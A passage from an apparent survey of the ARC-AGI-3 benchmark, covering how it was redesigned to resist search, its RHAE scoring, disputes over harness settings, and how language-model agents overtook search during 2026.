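Rudakov and colleagues attribute the result to the language models, which they think struggle to form and test hypotheses systematically. They conclude that an agent needs to keep track of states and choose its actions in a sensible order.

Some evidence supports this explanation. A frame has 4,096 cells, so a model that rereads its recent frames before every move soon runs out of room for them, as the Foundation points out in *ARC-AGI-3*. Abhiraj's trouble with comparing two frames also fits. But Rudakov and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, for example by giving GPT-4.1 the graph agent's map and list of untried actions and checking whether it finished more levels. Without that experiment, it's hard to separate the effect of poor state tracking from the effects of slow calls, an older model or an unfinished program.

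ARC Prize partly attributed the result to its own games. In its recap, it concluded that some were "too friendly to random search" and that an agent could get through a few without reasoning. It had intended the preview to find such problems, and its rules listed stress-testing the games as the first goal.

The evidence is stronger that agents could complete some levels without understanding them. Even the random agent, which understands nothing, finished six of the 25 private levels. The graph agent took a median of under 125 actions on each of the first four levels of as66. StochasticGoose completed two of the three private games. Some games were harder to complete this way, though, and the graph agent got stuck early in ls20 and ft09.

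These explanations are compatible, because a game can be easy to search and still expose a real weakness in a model that fails to solve it. But if the games were the main problem, harder games should stop the search agents even if language models stay the same. If the models were the main problem, better models, or better software around them, should be able to solve the original preview games.

Before the full benchmark came out in March 2026, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a reasoning model run Python code to look through its past actions and pick out what it needed. The Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that this system solved all three public games with about as many actions as people use. A harness from Symbolica AI also solved them, using one model to direct several others, which played the game and sent back short summaries.

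The Duke result partly supports Rudakov and colleagues, who argued that models lacked a good way to keep track of what had happened, because the Duke harness supplied one. The language model also solved ls20 and ft09, which the graph agent could not. But the models were newer by then, and both teams could study these three games while they built their systems, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the models, the record-keeping or the builders' knowledge of the games.

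## How ARC-AGI-3 was rebuilt to resist search

Search did well in the ARC-AGI-3 preview, as it had in 2020, when brute-force program search won a contest on the original ARC puzzles. The designers made the next set of puzzles harder to search after the 2020 contest, and they took similar steps with ARC-AGI-3 after the preview. The full benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has new games, tests that screen out levels a random agent can win, and a score that gives almost no credit to an agent that needs thousands of moves.

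### The 2020 contest and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 set, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising puzzles doesn't help.

The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to the Foundation's history in *ARC-AGI-3*. The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Such a program might have operations for rotating, cropping or recolouring a grid. It tries each operation, then each sequence of two, and so on, and keeps any sequence that works on all the example pairs. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two and a million of three, which a computer can try quickly, but there are a trillion sequences of six.

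Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two reasoning steps, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches. The survey lists this and the puzzles' vulnerability to brute-force search among the findings that led to ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, but its puzzles take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and some rules change with the context. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%. That entry, from a team at NVIDIA, was a network trained on synthetic puzzles that kept learning during the test.

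Guided search can still solve some of these puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without a neural network that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. It evolves candidate programs and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try, so it is much more selective than plain enumeration. Its score is still far below the 91.25% achieved by the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

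ARC-AGI-2 had another weakness, unrelated to search. Its public and private puzzles were so similar that a lab could generate millions of lookalikes and train a model on them. The Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it points out that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The Foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones.

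### The new games

The full benchmark has 135 games, and anyone can play 25 of them. The Foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test models that companies serve over the internet, and keeps the other 55 fully private for its contest.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The Foundation told its developers to avoid games in which a single mechanic just gets bigger or harder, which rules out the easiest way to stop a search algorithm. Increasing the number of switches on a board from ten to 100, for example, would vastly increase the number of states without requiring the player to understand anything new.

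The Foundation also wanted every game to be new. To check whether two games differed enough, it asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Unlike the preview, the full benchmark has an undo button, which actually makes searching easier, though pressing it presumably counts as an action.

### What the random-play tests rule out

Before accepting a game, the Foundation ran software that played it at random, in three stages:

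- 50,000 actions, as a first check for levels that an agent can win by accident.
- 1,000,000 actions, during which every level after the tutorial had to stay unbeaten.
- Another 1,000,000 actions across all levels, partly to find crashes and other bugs.

It also applied its limit of one random win in 10,000 tries. If each try lasts 100 actions, this limit is about as strict as the million-action test, because a million actions make 10,000 tries. Over that many tries, random play would have a 63% chance of winning at least once on a level exactly at the limit. When tries are shorter, the million-action test is stricter.

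The Foundation estimates the chance of a random win from its state graphs of the levels. The tool that builds these graphs starts from the opening state, follows every valid action, and merges duplicate states, much as the preview's graph-search agent did. Unlike that agent, it can read the game's hidden state, so it can distinguish states that look identical on the screen.

Once the graph is complete, one can calculate a random agent's chance of winning from each state by working backwards from the end. A winning state has a value of 1, a losing state has 0, and any other state has the average value of the states its actions lead to. If a state has four actions, of which one wins and three lose, a random agent wins from there with a probability of 1/4. If the graph is too large to complete, the tool can still bound this probability, for example by counting every unexplored state as a loss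 for the lower bound and as a win for the upper bound.

The Foundation makes an exception for tutorial levels, where it accepts that a random agent will sometimes succeed. A random agent has a 1 in 355 chance of succeeding on the first level of ls20, about 28 times the normal limit.

All these tests concern random play, but a level can be almost impossible to win at random and still be easy to search. For example, a level might be a path of 12 squares, played with four arrow keys. On each square, one key moves the piece forward and the other three send it back to the start. A symbol on the square shows which key is correct. A random agent wins about one try in 17 million (4¹²), so a million random actions have about a 4% chance of completing the level. A graph-search agent never repeats a wrong key on the same square, so it needs at most 246 actions, compared with 12 for a player who can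 read the symbols.

In the preview, Rudakov and colleagues' agent completed the second level of ls20 in all five runs, needing about 3,200 actions. If the level stayed the same for the full release, a million random actions failed to complete it.

The Foundation's state graphs could also show how many actions a systematic search needs for each level, but the Foundation describes no limit on that number. Its main defence against search is the scoring.

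### How RHAE works

The score, RHAE, starts with a human baseline for each level. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, without instructions. It ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, which is the third-best player if four or five finished. It keeps a game only if at least two people completed all of it, so the baseline for a hard level may come from very few players.

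If the human baseline is *h* actions and the agent used *a*, the formulas are:

```
level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

game score  = the smaller of
              (a) sum of (weight × level score) / sum of all weights
              (b) sum of weights of completed levels / sum of all weights
```

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The total is the average over all games.

Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions penalizes inefficiency more heavily than the preview's formula did. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

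Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. The Foundation's formula assumes five levels; with six, the first would count for 1/21. The Foundation gives later levels more weight because early levels are easy and sometimes solved by chance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives another reason, which is that the weights reward agents that build on what they learned in earlier levels.

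The two caps limit the credit for unusually fast solutions. Without the 1.15 cap, an agent that found a two-move shortcut through a twenty-move level would get a hundred times the normal credit. Part (b) stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being faster than people on the others. An agent that completes three levels out of five can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

The Foundation also stops a model on each level after five times the human number of actions, mainly because long runs of frontier models cost tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that finishes exactly at this limit gets 4% for the level, so the Foundation considers the lost credit negligible.

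Suppose a game has five levels and a human baseline of 20 actions per level. A search agent finishes the first three levels in 40, 400 and 4,000 actions, then runs out of time.

| Level | Actions | Human actions ÷ agent's | Level score | Weight | Adds to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 25% | 1/15 | 1.667% |
| 2 | 400 | 5% | 0.25% | 2/15 | 0.033% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 3/15 | 0.0005% |
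| 4 | not finished | – | 0 | 4/15 | 0 |
| 5 | not finished | – | 0 | 5/15 | 0 |

The agent has completed 60% of the levels and scores about 1.7%, nearly all of it from the first level. A player who finishes only the first level, in 20 actions, scores 6.7%.

With the cut-off, the agent would have to stop after 100 actions on level 2. Its score would barely change, but it would have completed one level instead of three.

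### What the score rewards and what it hides

The Foundation defines intelligence as efficiency. It lists data, time, computation and risk as resources an agent might save, but counts only actions. People and programs both take actions, so it can compare them directly, and an agent that needs few actions must have learned a lot from each one. On the path with 12 squares, the searcher and the player who reads the symbols both reach the exit, but they differ in how many actions they take.

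RHAE also allows for some exploration. The Foundation based it on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that compares the route taken with the shortest possible one. RHAE instead compares the agent with people playing the game for the first time, who also had to find out how it worked.

The score hides most of what search can do, which is its main drawback for anyone interested in search. In the preview, the graph-search agent took about 69,000 actions to complete the sixth level of vc33, where a person needs about 50. Under RHAE, it would earn about 0.00005% for that level. The cut-off would stop it after 250 actions, so it would never reach the seventh and eighth levels, which it could complete much more quickly. Reporting the number of levels completed in runs without the cut-off, alongside the score, would solve this problem.

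RHAE also does not measure computation. It penalises search in the game itself, but an agent that has worked out the rules can try a million moves on an internal copy of the game and then play only the best ones. The Foundation plots the cost of each run next to its score, so readers can see heavy computation, but using more computation does not lower the score.

For private games this seems reasonable, because the agent first has to learn the rules from real moves, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. It's a bigger problem for the public games, since anyone can download them and search for solutions in advance. The Foundation wanted its game engine to produce at least 1,000 frames per second, and at that speed a program can try more than 80 million moves a day.

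### Why the official leaderboard excludes hand-built harnesses

For this and other reasons, the Foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions.

The ARC Prize Foundation excludes hand-built harnesses because they can contain their builders' understanding of the games. While developing the benchmark, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using only ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested them on the full public set. The results were extreme, with Opus 4.6 scoring 97.1% in one game and 0.0% in another. The Foundation concluded that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. But neither of those two games was among the three used to build the harnesses, so at least some of the benefit did carry over, though not reliably.

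At launch, the official test therefore gave models no tools and only a few sentences of instruction, saying they were playing a game and should try to win. None of the four frontier models in the launch results scored above 0.50%.

OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup was holding its models back. The two settings let a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. With them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

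Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses and reports the results separately. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness lets it use its provider's memory features. Both help the model remember what happened, but neither is supposed to include guidance on how to play.

Hand-written search agents don't fit either condition. The graph-search agent's rules about buttons and status bars are the kind of special preparation the Foundation wants to exclude. These agents can appear on the community leaderboard, and the Foundation may choose to verify an exceptional open-source entry. But the official leaderboard mainly compares commercial models with people, so it doesn't normally show how a simple search would do under the same conditions.

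### Search entries in the 2026 contest

The 2026 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, allows hand-built software. The organisers awarded a first milestone prize to the three best open-source entries as of June 30. ARC Prize (2026) describes all three as language-model agents.

The winner, The Duck, came from Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose. The Duck uses a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. The other two, Reki and forge, give a model images of the board and prompt it for the next action or actions.

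Reki keeps some ideas from the earlier search agents. It chooses fallback and exploratory clicks using hand-written rules that favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours, much as the graph-search agent's priority tiers did. Unlike the graph-search agent, Reki also stops clicking a type of object for the rest of the level if clicks on that type never change anything.

Still, the best entries relied less on hand-written parts than one might expect. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse. In forge, the components for proposing several actions and choosing among them were all switched off during the best run.

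ARC Prize's post gives no scores or level counts and doesn't cover entries below third place, so it shows that pure search no longer led, but not how far behind it was. Scarfe, who interviewed the Tufa Labs team, describes StochasticGoose as a brute-force method whose performance collapsed once the organisers started scoring action efficiency.

The Foundation also changed the scoring, so it's hard to tell how much of this decline came from the new games. The new games may be harder to search, or a search agent may complete nearly as many levels as before but get almost no credit for them. Running the preview's agents on the new games without a cut-off and counting the levels they complete would help settle this.

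### Liew's claim that trivial strategies reach every public game

Liew (2026) argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that the public games are far easier than their makers intended. According to Liew, an agent can win ten of the 25 games with a single blind action, eight more by repeating one action 50 to 200 times, and the remaining seven with other simple methods. If this were right, the random-play tests would have failed badly.

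Liew's own results cast doubt on the claim that ten games can be won with one blind action. If that were true, a random agent should have won at least some of them, but it played each of the 25 games for 200 actions and won none.

The supposed wins also can't be wins of whole games, because each game has at least six levels and one action can complete at most one. Yet Liew's main agent scores 0.2116 for four "solved" games, which matches giving each entire game the maximum level score of 1.15² (4 × 1.3225 ÷ 25). Under the official formula, completing only the first level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21 of that game, so four such games out of 25 would score less than 0.8%, not 21%.

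A software bug probably explains some of the wins. Liew found that a click with missing coordinates crashes the game engine, and the surrounding software then reports a win. This happened in 18 of the public games, including ft09. Liew says the agent's results did not depend on the bug, but its one-action wins on ft09 came immediately after the software logged an error. By comparison, Rudakov and colleagues' agent needed at least 48 actions to complete the first level of ft09 in the preview.

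The repeated-action wins are doubtful too. Liew's strategy for ls20 is to press the same arrow key 129 times, but the player has to change a key's shape before the exit will open, so walking in one direction shouldn't work. The first level gives the player three lives, and 129 is three times 43. More likely, the player ran out of steps three times and Liew's program recorded the end of the game as a win.

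The crash is a useful discovery, although Liew confirmed it only on a local copy of the software, not on the contest server. Liew also concludes that the public games are a poor test of intelligence. The Foundation agrees that public scores don't measure progress, but its reason is that people can prepare for games they have already seen.

Liew also entered the Kaggle contest with a breadth-first search that spends up to 180 seconds per level trying sequences of actions offline. It scored 0.30 on the public leaderboard, which almost certainly means 0.30%. The scale appears to run to 100, since Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 on the same leaderboard for an agent built on a language model. Liew reads the 0.30 as 30% and calls it better than the preview's winning 12.58%. A score of 0.30% would put the search in the same range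 as the frontier models at launch, though they played a different set of games.

### Why 12.58% and "below 1%" are not comparable

Soon after the launch, UDDITwork published *The AI Benchmark Where Simple Beats Smart* on a site for software developers. The post reported that simple algorithms had scored 12.58% on ARC-AGI-3 while every frontier model scored below 1%, and concluded that old-fashioned search was 30 to 50 times better.

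The two scores come from different tests. StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on ARC Prize's three private preview games in August 2025, while the models scored below 1% on the full benchmark in March 2026. By then, ARC Prize had also changed the scoring by squaring the efficiency ratio, giving later levels more weight, and adding the cut-off.

The formula alone can change a score substantially. The search agent in the worked example scores 1.7% under RHAE. Under the preview's formula, which averaged the unsquared ratios over all levels, the same run would score (50% + 5% + 0.5%) ÷ 5, or 11.1%. Converting StochasticGoose's 12.58% to RHAE would require knowing how many actions it used on each level, but the result would certainly be lower.

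StochasticGoose, which scored the 12.58%, has a neural network and picks its actions partly at random, although the post also attributes that score to "non-neural, deterministic algorithms". The preview's graph-search agent, which has no neural network, scored only 3.64%.

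## How language models overtook search on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

When the full ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. Better models and better harnesses each explain part of the rise, but both changed within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Search also returned in a new form in several of the strongest agents, which work out a game's rules, write them down as a program, and then search inside that program instead of in the game.

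### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's two harnesses, Standard (the model's own notes only) and Provider Adapter (the provider's memory features). For models up to July, the scores under "Standard" come from the official harness of the time.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four models at launch | 0.5% | – |
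| July 9 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates and most of the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model but not the harness used. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report of the final results, which ARC Prize released on December 4. Faisal also says GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with the adapter, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

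GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, where it beats Astra by 11 points.

A model that scores 100% has completed every level of every game, but it may have taken more actions than the human baseline on some levels, because RHAE gives up to 132% for a level finished in fewer actions than the baseline. If two levels each have a baseline of 20 actions, a model that takes 22 on one gets 83% for that level, but it can make up the loss by finishing the other in 17.

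ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, though before the launch it had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Brute-force methods still need far more actions.

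The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, about $13 per game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

Many other models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, and a high score on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee a high score on it. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. Some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the harness, since ARC Prize's list doesn't show which one each model used.

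The most direct comparison with search comes from the Kaggle contest, where all entries face the same limits on hardware and time. On its public leaderboard, Liew's breadth-first search scores 0.30 and Frieder's language-model agent scores 75.56. The search may have completed more levels than its score suggests, but it was far less efficient than humans.

The 2025 preview did not show whether search had won because the games were too easy or because the models were too weak. Both explanations now seem right, since harder games and a stricter score have dropped search to the bottom of the table, and better models have solved those harder games.

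### What the official harness threw away

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. It found two causes in the official harness.

After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. If a model playing ls20 worked out on move 30 that stepping on a certain square changes the key, but didn't put this in a note, it had to work it out again on move 31.

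The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the limit allowed about 42 frames. By the third or fourth level of a game, the model's context no longer included how it had solved the first.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Together, the changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth. OpenAI reports only the combined score, so it's unclear which change helped more. It estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

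The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models played different games. OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score is for the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held for the 38.3% result, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5.

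The September results show an even larger effect of the harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference. On the Standard harness it matters a lot, probably because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move, and more thinking helps it do so. (The result for "none", which is twice as high as the one for "low", doesn't fit this pattern, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.)

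In the bottom row, reasoning is turned off, so the adapter should have little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must therefore come from something else, most likely keeping a fuller record of the conversation.

### Which settings are fair

ARC Prize first defended its setup by saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, then took a different position. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if ARC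 Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

This distinction seems sensible because a summary of earlier moves contains only what the model learned about ARC-AGI-3 by playing, whereas the 2025 graph-search agent had built-in rules about buttons.

ARC Prize also kept the Standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same interface and because the organisers think a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, which makes it easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW itself, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the first score came from the adapter. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large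 gain for two months.

### Would memory have saved the 2025 models?

The 2025 agent's hand-programmed state graph also kept track of what had happened. OpenAI's experiment supports Rudakov and colleagues' view that language models lost partly because they lacked such a record, since the same model nearly tripled its score when its harness stopped deleting what it had learned.

However, OpenAI tested a model from July 2026, so the experiment doesn't show that the models of 2025 would have done well with better memory. The main language-model entry in the preview contest used GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, so the first of OpenAI's two settings would have had little reasoning to preserve. The second could have given GPT-4.1 a longer history, but the model would also have had to draw the right conclusions from it.

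Scores on the official harness suggest that the models themselves got much better at ARC-AGI-3. Without the provider's memory features, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% may be harder to compare with these scores, because The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, even though ARC Prize had time to test only one reasoning setting.

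For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning to see how the models went wrong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis covered 160 runs and found three recurring errors. This suggests that the models had problems with reasoning as well as memory, but the analysis can't fully separate the two because a model that loses its earlier thoughts may reason badly as a result.

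However, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness with a memory and a place to run code, in which GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and completed 118 levels. OpenAI said the same model "could barely play the games at all" in the official harness. This result makes it quite plausible that other early models were also better than their scores. Testing whether this was true of the 2025 models would require running them in a modern harness on the preview games.

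### Searching in a program instead of in the game

The NVIDIA harness does more than store a history. It also lets the model write an executable world model, which is a program that predicts what each action will do. Agents of this kind usually work in a loop:

1. The agent plays a few actions and records the frames.
2. It writes a program that is supposed to reproduce the game's rules.
3. It runs the program on the actions it has already played and compares the predictions with the recorded frames. If they differ, it revises the program.
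4. It searches for a sequence of actions that wins in the program.
5. It plays that sequence in the real game. If something unexpected happens, it goes back to step 2.

The search in step 4 can be the same breadth-first search that a training-free agent would use, but it costs no real actions.

The game ft09 shows how much this can save. Suppose a level has 16 answer cells in two colours, and that clicking a cell also changes some of its neighbours. The model might write the rules like this:

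```
def click(board, cell):
    for c in affected[cell]:        # the cell and some neighbours
        board[c] = other_colour(board[c])

def won(board):
    return board == target          # read from the goal squares
```

The level has 65,536 states with 16 possible clicks in each, so a complete state graph has more than a million transitions to test. The agent with the program can learn which cells each click affects by clicking every cell once. Because a second click on a cell undoes the first, any solution reduces to a set of cells to click once each. A computer can try all 65,536 such sets almost instantly. The agent then needs at most 16 more clicks, for a total of at most 32 real actions.

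Learning rules works because a rule, unlike a state graph, also covers states the agent has never seen. If the agent learns from one state that clicking a cell changes its colour, it can apply that rule to all 65,536 states.

The check in step 3 cannot test whether the program has the right goal until the agent first completes a level, because before then the agent's record contains no examples of winning. The program can predict every frame correctly and still have the wrong goal, for example to make all the cells the same colour. The agent has to guess that the goal squares show a target. A model's training probably helps most with this guess, because the training data includes many puzzles in which the player has to copy a pattern.

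### Does the program have to be code?

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* described an early version of this approach. Its agent keeps its world model as a Python program, checks it against earlier observations, and simplifies it, on the assumption that a simpler program is more likely to be right. The researchers supplied the software that runs the loop, checks the program and carries out the plans, but no rules or hints about particular games.

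It was unclear which of the many parts mattered, so a controlled study in July 2026 compared four versions on the 25 public games. The first described the rules only in text, and the second wrote them as code in any form. The third was also prompted to simplify the code, and the fourth had to use a fixed format and reproduce the recorded observations exactly. The main experiment used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

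All four versions, including the one that wrote no code for its world model, scored higher with the stronger model and with more effort. A model's ability to work out rules therefore seems to matter however it writes them down.

GPT-6 Astra's official runs support the same conclusion. The two official harnesses don't let it run code, so it wrote its world model in its notes, using its own compact shorthand. In one game, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behavior in Claude Opus 5, which translated games into algebra and came up with equations for reflections.

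GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search tools when ARC Prize gave it a harness that could run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what it observed.

### 99% on the public games

The highest scores for this method on the public games come from a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Schema divides the task into two problems. The model first has to decide what the objects in a frame are and which of their properties matter. Then it has to work out how each action changes the objects and write that as a program. The model tests the program against the history of the game and uses it to plan.

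Schema does not change the models it uses. It scored 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness.

These scores include some second attempts. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 replayed it, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better score. They did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, using more reasoning effort the second time. They set this rule in advance, but it can only raise the score, and no single model achieved the 98.98%. The games are also public, so the builders could have studied them while developing the harness.

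NVIDIA's harness started from a design with 1,821 lines of prompts for six roles and a 4,690-line engine for testing rules against past moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* replaced all this with one agent, 50 lines of instructions and the general features of NVIDIA's software. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 85.1% with the simpler harness. In 22 of the 25 games, the agents saved code for their world models, about 200 lines per game on average. Such short instructions can contain little of the builders' knowledge of particular games, so most of what was in that code probably came from the model.

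### The offline contest

The Kaggle contest tests whether any of these methods work on private games with limited hardware. Entries run without internet access, so they can't call a frontier model and have to use one that fits on the machine provided.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to the results ARC Prize released in December, and Fields Model came second. Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 preview with StochasticGoose, whose small network learned only while it played.

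By June 2026, Tufa Labs had switched to a completely different approach with The Duck, which runs on the open language model Qwen 3.6 27B. According to ARC Prize, The Duck turns the game state into Python variables, then repeatedly reasons, runs code, acts and looks at the result. It can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When its context window fills up, it deletes its oldest messages, much as the official harness did. Tufa Labs attributes its gains to using images and to better underlying models. Its winning entry in December may have worked differently from The Duck.

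Frieder's system shows how such an agent can keep a record. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single GPU for nine hours. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and any scripts it might need again in files that remain available after the conversation grows too long to keep.

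Like the graph-search agent's list of tried actions, the list of ruled-out ideas stops the agent from repeating failed experiments, but it is far more efficient. When the graph-search agent clicks a grey block and nothing happens, it learns about only one block in one state, whereas Frieder's agent can conclude that grey blocks are just walls and ignore them for the rest of the game.

The system has no learned exploration policy and doesn't train on the test games. However, of its two final submissions, the one for ARC-AGI-3 switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

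Alexis Fox and colleagues took first place in the contest's paper track with a method that stores all of a model's observations and actions and lets the model search that history with code.

### Search, learning or both?

If a language model wins by writing a breadth-first search, the win could also be credited to search. The results above let us check what happens when one part of this combination is missing or changes.

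Search without a language model does very badly under the new scoring; Liew's search scored 0.30. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% without being able to run search code. It may still have searched in a looser sense, by considering several plans in its reasoning before choosing one, but it didn't need a program that searched systematically.

Changing only the model also makes a large difference. In NVIDIA's harness, with the same tools for writing and searching programs, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%. Changing only the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score even more, from 13.3% to 85.1%, although the two tests had different budgets. Search can't explain all of that gain, because the harness also improved the model's memory, and OpenAI's two settings had already raised the score to 38.3% without any code.

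Learning seems to handle the harder part of these games, which is finding the rules and guessing the goal. Once an agent has a correct program for a level of ft09, almost any textbook search can find the solution. Search is still valuable, especially for weaker models that would make mistakes if they planned a long sequence of moves without it.

One could test this more directly by giving the programs a model writes to a simple hand-written planner. If the planner does as well as the model, the model's own search code adds nothing beyond what a programmer could have supplied. If it does worse, the model must also be learning how to search each game, for example by identifying and skipping pointless moves.

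## Atari games: search that exploits a repeatable simulator

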